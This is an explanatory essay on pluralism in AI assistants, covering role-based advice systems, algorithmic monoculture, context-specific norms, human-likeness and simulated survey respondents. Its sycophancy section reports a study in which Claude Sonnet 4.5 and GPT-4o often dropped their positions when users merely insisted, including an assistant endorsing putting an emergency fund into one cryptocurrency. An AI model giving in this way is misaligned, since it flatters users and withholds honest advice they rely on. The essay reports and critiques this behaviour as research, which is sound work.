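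Some decisions shouldn't follow public opinion. Ratto and colleagues imagine a patient whose chronic pain is getting worse. The earliest specialist appointment is in six weeks, and the patient can't afford more time off work. In their system, three components would argue from the positions of a clinician, a patient advocate and a clinic with few appointments. An explicit rule, such as putting clinical risk first, would then settle the conflict, and the system might advise a reassessment through the clinic's usual route for urgent cases. An assistant that sampled its answers from public opinion could give two patients with the same symptoms opposite advice.

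Ratto and colleagues have not built or tested this system. If one model played all three roles, its answers in those roles might differ as little as the answers of Pew's twins did.

Variety between systems can still protect people. Sorensen and colleagues cite work showing that decisions become less fair when many organisations use the same algorithm. If ten employers each had an independent 50% chance of rejecting an applicant, all ten would reject the applicant in about one in 1,000 cases. If they all used the same model, that would happen half the time. Random verdicts would also make rejection by all ten rare, but they would treat identical applicants differently. Separate systems with different, defensible criteria would be better.

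### Disagreement under pressure

An assistant could match the public's spread of opinion by agreeing with every user. If its users were representative and it repeated each user's opinion on education spending, its total variation distance from the public would be 0, but it would not show any user a different view.

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) raise this objection to judging pluralism across all users. They want an assistant to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only for a reason. They argue that RLHF works against this, because users annoyed by an answer tend to prefer a reply that gives in.

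To test this, they wrote 198 conversations about health, money, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each, the user asks for advice while expressing a contested view, then insists on a stronger version of it without giving a new reason. In their example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The assistant warns against the plan but endorses it after the user calls the assistant too cautious.

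| Result after the user insisted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The model moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position based on a new reason or value | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

These figures are good evidence that the two models often gave in, but they probably overstate how often giving in was a fault. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations. The three annotators were also told to count unclear cases as giving in, so that rate is more likely too high than too low, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a lower bound. Both models are older than today's leading ones.

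The study's combined score is less reliable. A reply scores zero unless it acknowledges that its view is only one of several, and only 11.6% of Claude's replies to the insistent users did so. The average over all conversations therefore couldn't exceed 0.116, but the study reports 0.21.

The models resisted most on disputed facts and least on relationships and work. Giving way on personal matters is sometimes right, because a user who insists on putting family before a promotion has told the assistant what matters to them, even if they have offered no new argument. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that people will disagree about what counts as a good reason, and that a scoring guide limited to peer-reviewed evidence would give different results from one that also included lived experience.

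Showing users other views may not make them less polarised. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments on social media in which exposure to opposing opinions had no effect or hardened people's positions. But an assistant can still be useful by helping users understand why others disagree, even if they keep their own opinions.

### Appropriateness to context

Leibo and colleagues doubt that any single standard could suit every use. They start from appropriateness, a community's sense of how to speak and behave in a given situation. Its members maintain that sense through approval and disapproval. For example, an assistant for comedy writers may swear, but one for a kindergarten teacher should not. They argue that a model designed to suit every audience ends up sounding like a corporate helpline.

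They also reject the search for values that everyone would share if misunderstandings were cleared up. In their view, societies contain lasting disagreements and hold together through norms, courts and legislatures that manage conflict. They propose that one company supply a general model with basic safety and legal safeguards, and that communities and app developers adapt copies to their own norms. Making one model represent everybody would then matter less, because people could choose another.

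On education spending, a debating app could argue whichever side a student picked, a teaching app could explain all the positions, and a polling simulator could reproduce the public's split. Whether a model should mirror a population therefore depends partly on what is appropriate for the application. Leibo and colleagues agree that mirroring is especially important in social science simulations.

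This approach still leaves open what limits to set. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what a community finds appropriate may be morally wrong, and give the example of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They have no general rule for when the company that supplied the model should intervene. People who pick assistants that share their outlook might also encounter less disagreement than they do now.

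Having many assistants to choose from gives people variety only if the assistants differ. Models from different companies already give similar answers to creative requests, and adapted copies of one model could retain its tendencies. An assistant also has to know its setting, but Leibo and colleagues warn that using details such as a person's age, race or location could compromise privacy and lead to discrimination.

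### Should models be more human-like?

Representing how people differ is a separate goal from behaving like a person. A model could report a split of opinion in plain percentages without sounding human, while another chatted warmly and gave everyone the same view. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) argues that developers should measure human-likeness separately from what people prefer. Human-like text makes simulations more faithful and conversation more natural, but makes impersonation and manipulation easier. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) recommends naming the specific features to reduce, because "humanlikeness" means too many things.

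Users don't always want a human-like assistant. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of writing with an AI agent, participants generally said that a tool didn't need to seem human, and one feared that a more human-like agent could replace people. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be AI's ultimate goal, partly because AI doesn't need to share people's biases. This fits the evidence from psychology experiments that some of what post-training removes is human error.

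An assistant that no longer behaves like people may understand them less. The evidence is mixed, since post-trained models were often better than base models at stating a group's opinions but worse at predicting how people bargain over repeated rounds. Someone preparing for a negotiation needs an assistant that can predict when the other side will hold a grudge, but the assistant doesn't need to hold grudges itself. Developers can test how well it predicts people's behavior directly, without making it imitate people in ordinary conversation.

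### When simulations replace participants

An institution that can predict what people would say may stop asking them. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a clinic that tries treatments on a simulation of a patient, Diego, and then acts on the results. This might spare Diego a harmful treatment, but it could also leave him out of decisions about his own care. Employers could likewise predict who would join a union, and governments could predict who would protest. The paper doesn't object to all simulation, but it argues that the danger is greater when the data come from people who never consented, when marginalised groups are misrepresented, or when an institution prefers simulation because real people would be slower, costlier or more resistant.

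*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) would require affected communities to help design a simulation, check it and interpret its results. Community members may notice errors that technical reviewers miss, because they know how people around them behave. This requirement is reasonable for a government deciding which schools to close, but it is a lot to ask of a company testing slogans.

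Simulation is most tempting for groups that surveys struggle to reach. Leibo and colleagues suggest that simulated participants might give these groups more presence when communities design AI systems. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that simulated samples could instead hinder the groups' inclusion in research. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) adds that such samples may make groups look more uniform than they are and reinforce stereotypes. The warnings seem better founded for now, because Pew's twins were less accurate for Black adults than for the public as a whole. To check a simulation of a hard-to-reach group, researchers would also need answers from its members, which are the data they lack.

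50+1, a site that combines polls, excludes any that contain AI-generated respondents, because it defines a poll as asking people how they feel. Pew, whose twins were an experiment, says it doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) sets out proposed rules that would require researchers to identify AI-generated responses, explain how they made them, and report how many human responses each estimate is based on.

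More accurate simulations wouldn't remove the objection to replacing people. Leibo and colleagues note that consulting real participants could make them more willing to accept the outcome, even if simulated ones would have given exactly the same answers. Consultation can also change what people think, and a forecast of a vote doesn't give a government the authority that the vote would.

AI can instead help more people take part. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), people could discuss a proposed city project with two AI agents before commenting on it, so the criticism and ideas came from humans. The participants were paid online workers with no stake in the fictional city. The method also did not work for those who started out strongly negative, whom a real city would need to hear from.
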